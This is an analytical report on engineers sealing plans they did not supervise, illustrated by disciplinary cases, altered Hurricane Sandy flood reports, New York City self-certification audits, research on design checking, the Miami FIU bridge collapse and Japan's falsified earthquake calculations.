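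- An October 2023 complaint combines lack of responsible charge with fraud, incompetence and several other allegations. It was still in initial review.
- The third alleges that an engineer did not control the person who prepared the plans. The corporation closed it without a final order against the engineer.

None of the three had led to discipline by then. Two of the forgery cases had already ended in final orders, and four more were going to the board in February.

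Florida's cost awards help explain the difference. In three forgery cases with a single respondent and project, including one from a May 2024 order, the costs were between $68 and $107. In five negligence cases, they ranged from $2,344 to $5,958. Two of those five come from the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Latest Engineer Discipline*, a 2016 newsletter, so even ten years ago a negligence case could cost dozens of times as much as a forgery case does now. Much of the money in negligence cases presumably goes to consultants. A plan-stamping case needs witnesses and records that the engineer has good reason to withhold, though it may not need a consultant to redo the structural calculations.

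Prosecutors also have reason to charge unlicensed practice, since they can prove it from the licence register and some evidence of the work. The fines can be higher too. In one case described in Grigg's *Report on Disciplinary Actions* (2025), the Arkansas board imposed $5,000 for each of four violations after a hearing.

### Rare misconduct or rare detection

The number of orders depends on how many engineers stamp plans, how likely somebody is to complain about them, and how likely the board is to prove it. Five orders could mean that ten engineers did it and boards caught half of them, or that 500 did it and boards caught one in a hundred. Dividing the orders by the number of licensed engineers would not separate these three factors.

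Only three of the 217 complaints mention plan stamping, which may mean that it is rare. An engineer who sells seals risks a licence that took years to earn, and competitors and former employees have reasons to report it. People also complain to boards about matters as varied as unpaid bills and a disputed charge for damaging a gate, so if plan stamping were common, more complaints might mention it.

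But homeowners and rival engineers complain about defects they can see, such as a cracked wall or a load missing from a drawing, and they can't see whether the engineer was present while the designer worked. Some of the hundred or so complaints about deficient documents may involve engineers who never supervised the work, but a board that can prove negligence doesn't need to find out. The numbers also depend heavily on a few people who file repeatedly. One person filed at least four of the Florida complaints about aluminium structures, all of which the corporation closed without a final order.

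An engineer whose seal is forged has reason to complain, and in the North Bay Village case that engineer did. With plan stamping, nobody has much reason to complain unless the building fails or the parties get into a dispute. The engineer and the designer have both been paid, the owner has a permit, and the building department has the seal it asked for.

Boards therefore probably detect plan stamping only rarely, however common it is. They have also disciplined engineers over sealed solar plans (see the next section), but those cases came to light partly because the number of seals was unusually high. An engineer who stamps only one set of house plans a month would leave much less evidence.

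A random audit could separate the two explanations. Boards already run such audits for continuing education by asking some licensees for proof of their courses, which is partly why there are so many orders on that subject. A board could also pick sealed designs at random from building department files, ask each engineer for the records behind them, and interview the people who drew the designs. North Carolina's record-keeping rule would make such an audit fairly cheap, because the engineer would have to produce the evidence. Even a sample of a few hundred designs would give a better estimate of how common plan stamping is than decades of complaints.

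Boards may find it hard to get the staff for this, as some have recently been at risk of abolition. In 2025, Florida legislators proposed abolishing the state's separate engineering board, then withdrew the bill. In Alaska, the governor vetoed a bill to extend the board for engineers, architects and surveyors on June 18, 2026, less than two weeks before the board was due to expire. The legislature overrode the veto the next day, 45 to 15. Alabama's legislature will decide in 2027 whether to continue its board, and typically extends it for only one to four years at a time.

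## Sealing at high volume: solar panels, storm claims and self-certified permits

Rooftop solar, flood claims after Hurricane Sandy and New York City's self-certified building permits have all needed large numbers of professional signatures. Investigators found the problems in all three markets by means other than counting seals.

### Remote stamps for rooftop solar

A contractor who puts solar panels on a house may need an engineer's seal for the structure, the wiring or both. The local building department decides which drawings need one, and many ordinary houses need none. Because an engineer generally needs a separate licence for each state, contractors who work in several states often buy seals through a company with engineers licensed in all of them.

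GreenLancer's *Solar PE Stamping Services* page offers a network of engineers whose licences cover all fifty states. The contractor sends the address, equipment specifications and roof framing details. Depending on the service, the engineer either reviews and seals the contractor's drawings or works on a complete new set. The page doesn't promise a turnaround time. It says that expedited review is often available for a higher price and that missing framing information can delay a job.

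The page gives two accounts of when an engineer may seal plans. It defines responsible charge as preparing the work or directly supervising it, but later says an engineer can stamp another designer's plans if the engineer "actually reviews the work" and takes responsibility for it under the state's rules. A thorough review with a written evaluation would be enough in New York, but a review of finished drawings would not be enough in North Carolina. A contractor who orders a "stamped drawing review" in North Carolina may therefore be ordering something the engineer can't lawfully provide.

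In *PE stamp fees*, a post on an online forum, Arias asked what a solar engineer should charge to stamp plans for slightly more than 50 homes a month, an arrangement the company had not yet started. At that volume, one engineer working full time would have a little over three hours for each home, which might be enough for a simple roof if the information about it was good.

Solar plans are harder to seal in bulk than roof trusses because the engineer has less reliable information about the structure. A truss factory builds what is on the drawing, but a solar engineer has to find out what somebody else built, perhaps decades ago. If the engineer doesn't visit, the contractor's photographs and measurements may be the only evidence of what holds the roof up.

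### A Minnesota roof with the wrong framing

In 2022 a contractor hired an engineer in California, also licensed in Minnesota, to prepare plans for solar panels on a Minnesota house. The *Stipulation and Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design, records that he did not visit the house and used only the contractor's photographs. He signed the plans on September 1. The contractor began installing rails on the roof in early November, and soon afterwards the owner reported wet attic insulation where the contractor had drilled through the roof.

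The owner commissioned a report from another engineer, who found that the plans showed roof trusses, but the roof actually had two-by-four rafters. Nothing indicated that anyone had analysed whether the roof could carry the panels. The plans also allowed an 18-inch fire setback, a strip of roof kept clear of panels. The code required at least 36 inches on both sides of the ridge when panels covered more than 33% of the roof, and these covered 64%.

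The engineer replied that his office had checked the photographs against the drawings, then produced drawings and calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects". He meant this as a defence, but it suggests that other roofs may have been handled the same way, though the order does not give a number.

The board found that the engineer had done "substandard work" on the plans and that this had damaged the house. It did not find that he had sealed somebody else's work, and he said his office had drawn the plans. The water came in through the contractor's holes, and the order doesn't explain how a mistake about the framing made the roof leak. But without the leak, the owner would have had little reason to pay a second engineer to look at the plans.

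The Minnesota board reprimanded the engineer and ordered him to pay $7,000 and take two hours of ethics training. It also revoked his licence, but stayed the revocation on the condition that he complete the probation he was already serving in California in another case. If he does, the Minnesota revocation will be cancelled.

The California case was closer to plan stamping, though it did not involve solar panels. The accusation attached to the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Stipulated Settlement and Disciplinary Order* (2024) concerns a workshop on a steep site in La Habra Heights. The homeowner used Upwork, a freelancing website, to hire a company for the engineering, but the company's owner had no engineering licence. In June 2020 the homeowner submitted the company's plans to the city with an engineer's seal on them. The engineer and the company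 did not sign the agreement making him its supervising engineer until August.

The city twice sent the plans back for corrections. The company's owner eventually withdrew and refunded $2,300, and the homeowner complained to the board when the engineer would not take over. The board charged the engineer with incompetence, partly for failing to supervise the owner adequately, and with aiding unlicensed practice. He agreed that the board could establish a factual basis for the charges, and accepted 35 months' probation and $7,500 in costs. A count of plan-stamping orders based on the names of the charges would omit this case.

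### An Ontario drawing sealed by its address

The Ontario engineer sealed a drawing he had neither prepared nor checked. The province's engineering regulator published the decision in Engineering Dimensions as a *Summary of Decision and Reasons*. In October 2015 a solar installer measured and photographed a house in Markham. It then verbally asked the engineer's firm to assess the roof and to review and approve a plan of the panels.

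The engineer sent the installer's first drawing back unsealed. The installer prepared two more, with different dimensions and a different pitch for the same roof, and the engineer sealed those on October 16 without visiting the house. On December 30 he also sealed the first drawing, "based on the address of the property without checking the Drawing". That drawing had the wrong roof slope and dimensions and did not identify critical parts of the framing.

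More than three years later, the homeowner began to worry that the panels were making her house shift. The same engineer came to inspect the house but did not climb into the attic to examine it closely. He sealed a report stating that the panels had not caused the drywall cracks, and later sealed another stating that the roof was strong enough. An independent engineer hired by the regulator found that the first report lacked enough data and analysis and that the second showed poor knowledge of the codes. The decision does not settle whether the panels caused the cracks.

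The engineer admitted negligence and other charges, including sealing a final drawing "not prepared or checked" by him. Under that wording, a proper check would apparently have been enough to avoid that charge. Hawaii's definition of plan stamping makes no exception for drawings that an engineer only checked.

In September 2022, almost seven years after he applied the seals, the discipline panel reprimanded the engineer and suspended his licence for three weeks. He also had to pass two examinations within a year or practise only under another engineer's supervision. The panel gave him credit for cooperating, but three weeks is still a short suspension for sealing a drawing by its address and then defending the roof in two inadequate reports.

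A homeowner's complaint started the Ontario case, and a homeowner's wet attic led to the second engineer's report in Minnesota. Neither decision mentions an unusual number of seals. The independent engineer in Ontario warned of "a significant public safety impact" if the project was part of a pattern, but the decision does not report that anyone checked the sealing engineer's other projects.

### Flood reports after Hurricane Sandy

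Hurricane Sandy hit the US East Coast in late October 2012. Many damaged houses were insured under the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs largely through private insurers. The policy covers structural damage caused directly by a flood. It excludes earlier defects, gradual settlement and ground movement, even movement caused by a flood. An engineer's opinion on why a foundation had cracked could therefore decide whether the insurer paid for the damage.

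*Murky Waters*, the New York State Attorney General's report on the programme, describes a shortage of experienced engineers and great pressure to process claims quickly. Scores of the engineers who judged structural damage were electrical or mechanical engineers. Many engineering firms charged the insurer a flat rate per report and paid local engineers much less to do the inspections. Most expert bills came to just under $2,500, and FEMA had to approve any bill above that amount. Insurers did not have to show the engineer's report to the homeowner.

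A lawsuit over a house in Long Beach, New York, exposed how these reports could be changed after the inspection. The district judge gives the fullest account in *Raimey et al v. Wright National Flood Insurance Company* (Bianco, 2014). An engineer inspected the house for the firm U.S. Forensic on December 4, 2012. In his report, he attributed the collapse of foundation walls around one corner to the flood and concluded that the house was not worth repairing. A partner in the firm, who had not visited the house, then edited the report as its "peer reviewer". The final version, dated January 7, 2013, attributed the damage to long-term movement of the building and the soil.

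The reviewer also changed the account of what the inspector had seen. The original report stated that the inspector could not examine the crawlspace thoroughly and that piles of sand hid the foundation. The final version left out both statements and described the exposed soil as "soft, wet and uneven". Only the inspector's name appeared on it, although the reviewer accepted in court that he himself could fairly be called its author.

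The owners found out because the inspector came back on January 25. According to United Policyholders' *Sandy insurers may have falsely denied LIers' claims, federal judge says*, the husband asked him why he had blamed erosion. The inspector said he hadn't and pulled out his original report, which the husband photographed. Three days later, the owners emailed a picture of it to a vice president of the insurer. The insurer still did not produce the original report when the owners sued.

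A magistrate judge penalised the insurer and its lawyers in November 2014, writing that the second engineer "did little more than review the photographs" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, *Citing startling findings, judge in Superstorm Sandy cases sanctions insurer*, 2014). He barred the insurer from using any engineer except the original inspector as an expert witness, and ordered its lawyers to pay the homeowners' legal costs for the motion and hearing. Bianco upheld the whole order on December 31.

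The ruling was about withheld evidence and did not decide what had damaged the house or whether either engineer had broken the licensing rules. Bianco objected to the deleted observations and the secrecy, but he had no objection to peer review itself and accepted that an honest reviewer might reverse a conclusion. The insurer's president defended the result by saying that the inspector had crawled under the house on his second visit and found that it had not shifted. That may be true, but the second visit was 18 days after the date on the altered report, so the report's observations can't have come from it.

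In an ordinary plan-stamping case, the person named on the document knows too little about the work. Here the inspector had seen the house, but apparently let someone else make the engineering judgment and accepted every change. That would be hard to reconcile with California's requirement of "independent judgment", although the court did not consider that question.

Other allegations from the same litigation are closer to plan stamping or forgery. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York described evidence in *In re Hurricane Sandy Cases* (2014) that the reviewer was named as the author of reports on two other houses he had never inspected. The homeowners said engineers without New York licences had done those inspections. An inspector for a second firm, HiRise Engineering, swore that the firm had "lifted my signature and seal" from his report and put them on a false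 one.

Estimates of how often firms changed reports vary widely. The inspector in the Long Beach case had done about 50 inspections and testified that reviewers had significantly altered four or five of his reports. The homeowners claimed that the new observations in his report also appeared, almost word for word, in 28 reports under the names of a dozen engineers. ABA Journal's *Were Hurricane Sandy damage reports altered to reduce payments to homeowners* gives the largest figure, more than 500 altered reports, which comes from the homeowners' lawyers. Some of those alterations could have been legitimate corrections.

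The criminal case was much smaller. In August 2016 the state's attorney general charged HiRise and a former manager with 25 counts of forgery, and also charged the manager with 25 counts of practising engineering without a licence. Newsday's *Queens man gets probation, fine in Sandy engineer reports case* (2017) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of unlicensed practice and that the state dropped the other 49. He admitted deleting a passage about a house being structurally unstable without consulting the engineer who had inspected it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

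HiRise pleaded guilty to a minor solicitation offence, accepted a permanent ban from the flood programme and agreed to pay $225,000. The manager's lawyer said the edits were "not substantive" and that neither the homeowners nor the insurer had lost money. Prosecutors charged nobody else.

The lawsuits also affected Sandy claims more widely. In March 2015 FEMA began collecting information from insurers to review those claims and the engineering reports behind them, according to NSPE's *Altered Engineering Reports Lead FEMA to Overhaul Flood Insurance* (2015).

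### New York City's self-certified permits

New York City's audits of self-certified building plans are better evidence of how common a problem is than complaints and lawsuits are. The city has audited these plans for more than twenty years, and for part of that time it chose them at random.

New York City introduced self-certification in 1995 to reduce a backlog of permits, according to Architectural Record's *Should Architects Self-Certify Building Plans*. An engineer or architect certifies that the plans comply with the building code and zoning rules, and the Department of Buildings issues the permit without examining the plans. The person certifying them may have designed every part of the building, so this is not plan stamping, but the city is still relying on a professional's signature instead of its own check. Under the department's *BB 2025-005* (2025), an accepted self-certification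 has the same force as approval after a full examination.

Most of the figures come from two audits by the New York City Comptroller, *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) and *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit of Professionally Certified Building* (2011). The others come from Insurance Journal's *'Self-Certified' NYC Building Plans Rife With Violations* (2008), The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022) and Architectural Record.

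| Period | Self-certified plans checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | The department's audit of 20% of 20,214 applications | Errors in 59% | New York City Comptroller |
| Fiscal 2001 | The Comptroller's own review of 73 applications | Errors in 67% | New York City Comptroller |
| 2006 | 600 new-building permits | Notices of possible permit revocation for 41% | Architectural Record |
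| 2007 | New-building permits | Notices of possible permit revocation for 51% | Architectural Record |
| 2008 | 869 plans | Objections to 727 (84%) | Insurance Journal |
| Fiscal 2010 | 6,687 applications, including zoning reviews and special audits | Revocation notices for 20.1% | New York City Comptroller |
| 2022 | Jobs still in the old filing system | Notices threatening self-certification rights for nearly half | The Real Deal |

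These figures don't form a trend because an error can be anything from the wrong fee to a missing fire exit, while a revocation notice requires a more serious problem. New buildings are also more complicated than small alterations. The audits also don't show that self-certified plans were worse than others, since city examiners find mistakes in ordinary applications too. But those applicants have to correct the mistakes before they get a permit, while a builder with a self-certified permit may already have started work.

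With those reservations, the results are poor. Even at the lowest rate in the table, one in five audited applications had a problem serious enough to put its permit at risk. The Comptroller's 2001 sample included 25 applications that the department had already audited, and those audits had missed problems in 14 of them.

The department also struggled to keep up with the number of applications. Self-certified applications rose from 35% of the total in fiscal 2001 to 45% in fiscal 2010. The department's policy was to audit a fifth of them. In fiscal 2010 its computer selected 10,094 filings, including amendments to earlier permits, but auditors completed only 5,543. Officials told the New York City Comptroller that auditors might skip assigned cases when they had too much work. In Brooklyn and Queens, the department left new buildings and major alterations out of the random audits and reviewed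 them only for zoning, so nobody routinely audited their fire safety or exits.

Some of this did not show in the public figures. The Mayor's Management Report included zoning reviews and special audits in its count, which brought the year's total to 6,687 audits and the audit rate to 24.4%, above the target. In 2016 the New York City Comptroller again recommended that the department seek more staff to handle the growing number of self-certified applications.

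By 2022 audits had fallen sharply as the city moved applications to a new online system, which could not yet record audits. The new system prevented some mistakes by rejecting forms with blank sections or options that did not fit the type of project. In testimony published as citymeetings.nyc's *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans* (2024), a department official said some audits now target particular professionals or types of work. Targeting probably finds more bad plans per audit, but the results can't show how common bad plans are overall.

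Checking every application would not have been very expensive. In 2008 the city's Independent Budget Office estimated that ending self-certification would require 69 more staff and cost $7.5 million a year, plus $1.5 million in the first year. The $7.5 million comes to about $276 for each of the 27,166 applications self-certified in fiscal 2010.

The department can revoke a permit if the applicant does not resolve its objections, and can take away a professional's right to self-certify after repeated failures. In 2003 it had no database of audit results for each applicant, so it could not systematically identify the worst ones. Only the state can revoke a professional licence. When the city set up its own process for punishing professionals, a spokesman for the state education department told Architectural Record that the process was "potentially in conflict with" the state's disciplinary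 system.

### Seal counts and how the problems came to light

Published orders rarely state how many documents one person sealed in a given period. Neither solar order does, and the New York City audits do not break down their results by applicant. The largest specific count is still the 724 alleged forgeries of a dead engineer's seal in Florida, or about ten a month.

The solar company in the forum post expected to need five times as many seals each month, and nothing suggests that it planned anything improper. A high number of seals is therefore weak evidence of misconduct by itself. A board judging a licensed engineer's output would also need to know how long each document took and how much of the work other people did.

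The Minnesota homeowner saw wet insulation within about two months of the engineer signing the plans. If the contractor had sealed the holes properly, perhaps no one would ever have noticed that the plans showed the wrong framing.

A random audit doesn't require damage to have occurred, so it can find a missing fire exit before anyone needs it. But New York's auditors compared plans with the code and did not ask who had made the design decisions, so plans that met the code would pass even if the seal was improper.

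The Sandy litigation came closest to showing who had done the engineering, because the court could order insurers to hand over drafts in more than 1,000 cases. In the Long Beach case, the inspector testified that he had rewritten the report himself after an "open discussion" by telephone. The reviewer did not remember any such conversation, and tracked changes in the Microsoft Word file showed that the reviewer had written the new conclusions.

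## What checking a finished design catches and misses

Involvement rules are based on the assumption that reviewing a finished design is a poor substitute for directing it. Research on structural failures and on checking provides only indirect evidence about that assumption, because it covers where errors come from and how many a checker removes but does not compare reviewed designs with supervised ones.

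### Which errors a reviewer could find

In 1976 Matousek and Schneider, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, published a survey of 800 cases of structural damage that researchers still use as a starting point. Insurance companies supplied the cases, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse). *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that the survey traced 37% of the errors to planning and design and 35% to construction. Even a perfect review of the drawings would therefore have missed a large share of the errors. The same publication describes a new exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, where four roof trusses collapsed in 2003. The first joint to fail had only 7 of its 33 steel dowels, a defect nobody could have found by checking the drawings.

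Matousek and Schneider looked more closely at 295 cases with errors in planning and design. Conceptual errors made up 34%, errors in structural analysis another 34%, and errors in drawings and specifications 19%. A reviewer can find an analysis error by repeating the calculation, but conceptual errors are harder to find this way because the calculation may be correct even when the structure was poorly conceived.

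The survey also recorded whether anyone had considered the load or other influence that started the damage. In 26% of 723 cases, nobody had. In another 26%, someone had considered it incorrectly, and in 16%, insufficiently. A reviewer who follows the designer's calculations line by line will not find a load the designer left out.

A later survey by Walker found a similar pattern, attributing 36% of failures mainly to a poor grasp of the loads or of how the structure would behave, and only 7% to serious mistakes in calculations and drawings. This gives the involvement rule some support, since engineers usually settle the loads and the structural system early. But a reviewer can also work out what the building has to resist without starting from the designer's calculations. Walker classed 90% of the main causes as human errors that checking and supervision could reduce, but did not separate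 the effect of checking from that of supervision.

Frühwald and colleagues warn that all such surveys are incomplete and biased, because the people involved often have reason to conceal facts. The surveys are also a poor guide to how often checking succeeds, because engineers presumably correct most of the mistakes they find on paper and never report them to a survey. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek 1979), for example, covers 275 errors described by consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. About three-quarters were discovered through damage to the structure, including 39 collapses and 172 instances of cracking, leaking, settling or similar trouble. Only 11 were found before construction.

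Dutch figures for when errors are found vary with how the incidents were collected. Terwel and colleagues compared 401 incidents from a building newspaper, 151 from arbitration awards and 189 from a confidential reporting system. In the newspaper and arbitration cases, 67% of the problems came to light once the structure was in use. In the reporting system, which also accepted mistakes that had done no damage, 27% came to light during design and 50% during construction. Local building control sent in nearly 70% of those reports, so official checks do catch errors, though nobody knows how many they miss.

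A design can also change after the review. The builders of an apartment building in Maastricht, completed in 2003, made the lowest balcony slab thinner to save money. A few months later a small concrete ridge under a column gave way, five balconies fell and two people died. A criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500, partly for inadequate control of that detail. A reviewer who had approved the original drawings would not have seen the thinner slab.

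### Planted errors and simulated designers

Researchers can count the errors a checker misses by planting them in the design. In *Human error in structural reliability IV*, Stewart and Melchers (1985) put several errors into wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and asked practising structural engineers to check the calculations. They compared detection with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent. They found the existing models of checking too simple.

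In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) modelled three kinds of checking. In self-checking, designers review their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer goes through the calculations. Overview checking is, roughly, a broader look at whether the results make sense. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates reassessing their examination answers, while the data on the other two came from practising engineers. Comparing self-checking with independent checking therefore also means comparing students with professionals. Stewart and Melchers call the results preliminary.

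*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) used error rates from surveys like these to simulate the design of a concrete beam. Engineering students had made errors, defined as answers more than 2.5% off, in about 1.3% of one-step calculations, and the rate rose in proportion to the number of steps. Professional engineers had misread a design chart about 2% of the time. The simulated designer took eleven steps, from looking up a deflection limit to choosing the steel bars, and rechecked the work whenever a result looked unreasonable. A beam depth counted as unreasonable if it was more than 50% above or below the correct value.

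| Kind of step | Errors per 100 designs before self-correction | After self-correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 20.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| All steps | 28.5 | 7.6 | 73% |

Self-correction removed nearly three-quarters of the errors in Stewart's simulation, but few of those involving tables. A misplaced decimal point makes a beam absurdly deep, while a number from the next row of a table usually gives a believable beam. Table errors rose from 22% of all errors before self-correction to 62% after it. Stewart admits that the limits of what looks reasonable are highly subjective. The simulation also gave the designer an unrealistic advantage, because the limits for the beam's depth depended on the correct answer.

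In a Dutch simulation, a superior's check added less than self-checking to the share of error-free designs. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Without any check, 78% of the designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a superior's check raised it to 89%. The superior only compared the result with what seemed realistic and sent it back if it looked wrong. If the value was still wrong after two rounds, the simulated office used it anyway.

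The superior's check had a larger effect on safety, because it removed nearly all the designs with far too little steel. De Haan and colleagues give failure probabilities 3.3 to 5.2 times higher with self-checking alone than with a superior's check as well. In an earlier version of the model, in de Haan's *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), the factor was 2.4 to 4.0. De Haan and colleagues warn in the 2014 paper that the underlying error rates are "quite subjective" and that the results are useful only for comparing design processes.

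Another simulation gave more encouraging results. *Error control in member design* modelled the design of a steel rafter and concluded that two separate checks would often virtually eliminate failures due to human error. It found that checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 were the most effective. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check catches, and the two checks' misses are unrelated, then checks with efficiencies *p* and *q* together miss (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the errors. Two checks at 0.6 would leave 16% of the errors, and two at 0.9 would leave 1%.

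Checkers often miss the same errors, though. Suppose the designer of a steel garage frame assumed too small an earthquake force. If two reviewers both start from that force, they can recalculate every column and still agree on the wrong size. A second review can be an efficient way to catch arithmetic mistakes, but it adds almost nothing when both reviewers rely on the same wrong assumption.

These studies also assume that the designer is trained. In the Dutch model, the superior checked work that an engineer had already checked. The gains from that second check do not show that a single check of an unlicensed designer's plans is enough, so the research supports Alabama's clause on reviewing another licensee's work more than it supports New York's broader rule.

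The simulated errors also don't come from AI systems, so students' rates of arithmetical error don't show how often an AI system gets a beam wrong. The pattern in the table above probably transfers better, because a plausible wrong number is hard to spot whatever its source. If AI-generated designs contain fewer absurd results, a reviewer who relies on a sense of what looks reasonable will catch a smaller share of the errors.

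The wind-load experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could plant errors in a set of AI-generated structural drawings, tell half the engineers that a colleague had drawn them, and record how long each engineer spent checking and what they found. The experiment would also test the NSPE panel's 1990 warning about relying too readily on design software.

### The Florida International University bridge

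On March 15, 2018, a partly built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. An independent engineering firm had reviewed the design and sealed letters certifying it. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), describes that review in unusual detail.

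The bridge was a concrete truss, and its 174-foot main span failed at the north end, at the node (meeting point) of a diagonal member, a vertical member and the deck. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on this node and its strength. The load was almost double FIGG's figure, according to Construction Dive.

Florida's transport department required an independent review for a bridge of this complexity. The reviewer had to use different software and methods from the designer's, which should reduce the chance of both making the same mistake. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, and its proposal had not budgeted for an outside firm. In June 2016 the department told FIGG to hire one.

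Louis Berger, the firm FIGG hired, first asked for $110,000. The two other bids were $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG by email that a lower fee might mean less effort, but the next day it agreed to do the same work for $61,000. It also cut the time from ten weeks to seven.

| Part of the design | What Louis Berger did |
|---|---|
| Foundations and supports | Reviewed the plans |
| The completed bridge as a whole | Built its own computer model |
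| Forces within the truss members | Analysed them |
| Nodes, where the members meet | Did not analyse them |
| The bridge at each stage of construction | Did not analyse it |

The bridge failed at a node during construction. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections at the start, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it. He also said the construction stages were outside his scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract scope, and the design standards that applied to the review required analysis of the construction stages. FIGG never authorised anything less than a full review, according to ENR's *Final collapse report details Miami bridge teams failures*.

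Louis Berger's sealed letters nevertheless certified that the plans had been "verified by independent review" and met the department's requirements, without mentioning the missing analyses. The firm was not qualified for this type of work. The department had rejected its application in 2013 because its engineers lacked the required experience. Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified, and the department's website wrongly listed it as such. The department did not check its own records when the letters arrived. It had also let the team submit the nearly complete plans for the main span without the reviewer's comments.

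The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It also criticised FIGG's response to the cracks that appeared at the node before the collapse, some of which were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. The bridge fell while a crew was retightening steel rods in the damaged diagonal on FIGG's instructions. FIGG had not asked for a review of the retightening because it did not regard it as a design change. The investigators concluded that it was one, and that an independent engineer should have reviewed it first.

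This case suggests that involvement in a design is not enough to prevent errors. The engineer of record was experienced and had made the faulty calculations himself, according to the NTSB vice chairman's statement in ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* (2019). He knew the design far better than a reviewer could in seven weeks, and he still trusted it when the bridge cracked. An independent engineer who had calculated the forces at the node would have had a good chance of finding the error. NTSB was more cautious and wrote that the collapse "might have been prevented" if the state's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check every node.

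The extra layer may also have made the others less careful. The vice chairman believed that every organisation on the project assumed anything the engineer of record approved must be all right. A sealed review can strengthen this trust when nobody asks what the reviewer left out.

### Japan's falsified earthquake calculations

The reviewer in Florida had to find an honest mistake, but a case in Japan involved deliberate fraud. A structural engineer there had faked the data meant to show that dozens of structures could withstand earthquakes. The fraud became public in November 2005, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

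An experienced observer could see some of the results. The Japan Times' *Aneha seen as just part of problem* (2006) quotes a member of a group that advises people living in defective housing. He visited an unfinished condominium a few days after the news broke and saw that the pillars from the second floor to the tenth all contained the same amount of reinforcing steel, and less than normal. The amount usually differs from floor to floor. Unlike the people who had approved the plans, he already knew that something was wrong.

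In Japan, designated agencies, some of them private, check that building plans comply with the law. After the scandal, government staff urgently inspected how one of these agencies had examined structural calculations and drawings. NILIM, a government research institute, supported re-checks of 103 buildings from the agencies' files and of 389 condominiums across the country. MLIT, the construction ministry, acknowledged that public faith in the verification and inspection system was "wavering considerably".

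The government's answer was more review. A revised Building Standards Law took effect in June 2007 with four main changes, which Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, lists:

- more detailed technical provisions
- a new system for judging structural calculations, which added a compulsory second review for some buildings
- recertification of the software used for structural calculations
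- stricter examination and inspection

Housing starts fell immediately. *Japan's housing starts down for fifth month* (The Financial Express, 2007), an AFP report based on official figures, gives the year-on-year change.

| Month in 2007 | Change in housing starts |
|---|---|
| July | −23.4% |
| August | −43.3% |
| September | −44.0% |
| October | −35% |
| November | −27% |

Housing starts in November totalled 84,252, about 31,000 fewer than a year before. The Japan Times' *Slowdown in housing starts* (2008) reports that condominium projects stalled and many construction firms went bankrupt. The government cut a growth forecast from 2.1% to 1.3%, partly because of housing. The Tokyo Reporter quotes the minister's defence of the reform: "We realized the process was not detailed enough."

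The timing strongly suggests that the new law caused most of the fall, but which part of the law was responsible is much less clear. Sumi writes that the technical requirements had not changed in any essential way and attributes the confusion to a lack of publicity. An article in The Times, summarised in Property Week, said the law was poorly explained and that the government had rushed it in. Stricter examination affected projects whether or not they needed the second review, and some designers may have had to wait for recertified software. Builders may also have started projects early to beat the June deadline, which would have made the following months look worse.

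The smaller falls in October and November suggest that at least some of the trouble was temporary. Applicants may have been learning the new procedure, or reviewers may have been catching up with their backlog. The monthly figures can't separate these two explanations, so they don't show that a second review cuts housebuilding by 44%, though they do show that a badly prepared one can seriously disrupt it.

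Housing starts also don't measure the benefits. To judge those, we would need to know how many errors and false calculations the new reviewers found, and how serious they were. Review could also reduce the number of false calculations, because an engineer who expects someone to repeat a calculation has less reason to fake it. That would be a benefit too, even though it would leave the reviewers with less to find.

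### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 100 designs a month need a second review and the available reviewers can finish 80. After six months, 120 designs are waiting, and a new one will wait about six weeks for its review to start. The reviewers could stop the backlog from growing by spending a fifth less time on each design. The waiting time would stop rising and the published figures would look better, but nobody outside the office would know which checks the reviewers had skipped.

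Whether an overloaded reviewer builds up a queue or checks less depends largely on who controls the reviewer's time. An official body that must complete a fixed procedure will tend to build up a queue, and applicants will complain. A private reviewer working for a fixed fee is more likely to do less. In Miami, the designer chose the reviewer, negotiated the price and set the deadline, and the review became cheaper and faster without any formal reduction in scope. Public offices can also do less, as New York City's auditors did when they had too much work and skipped some of their assigned building plans.

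A full review would have cost far less than the collapse. Louis Berger's original proposal was only $49,000 more expensive and three weeks longer than its final one. But more money alone would not have been enough, because the firm also lacked engineers with the right experience. Florida required at least three engineers with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges. If few firms have such engineers, paying more mostly affects which project gets them first.

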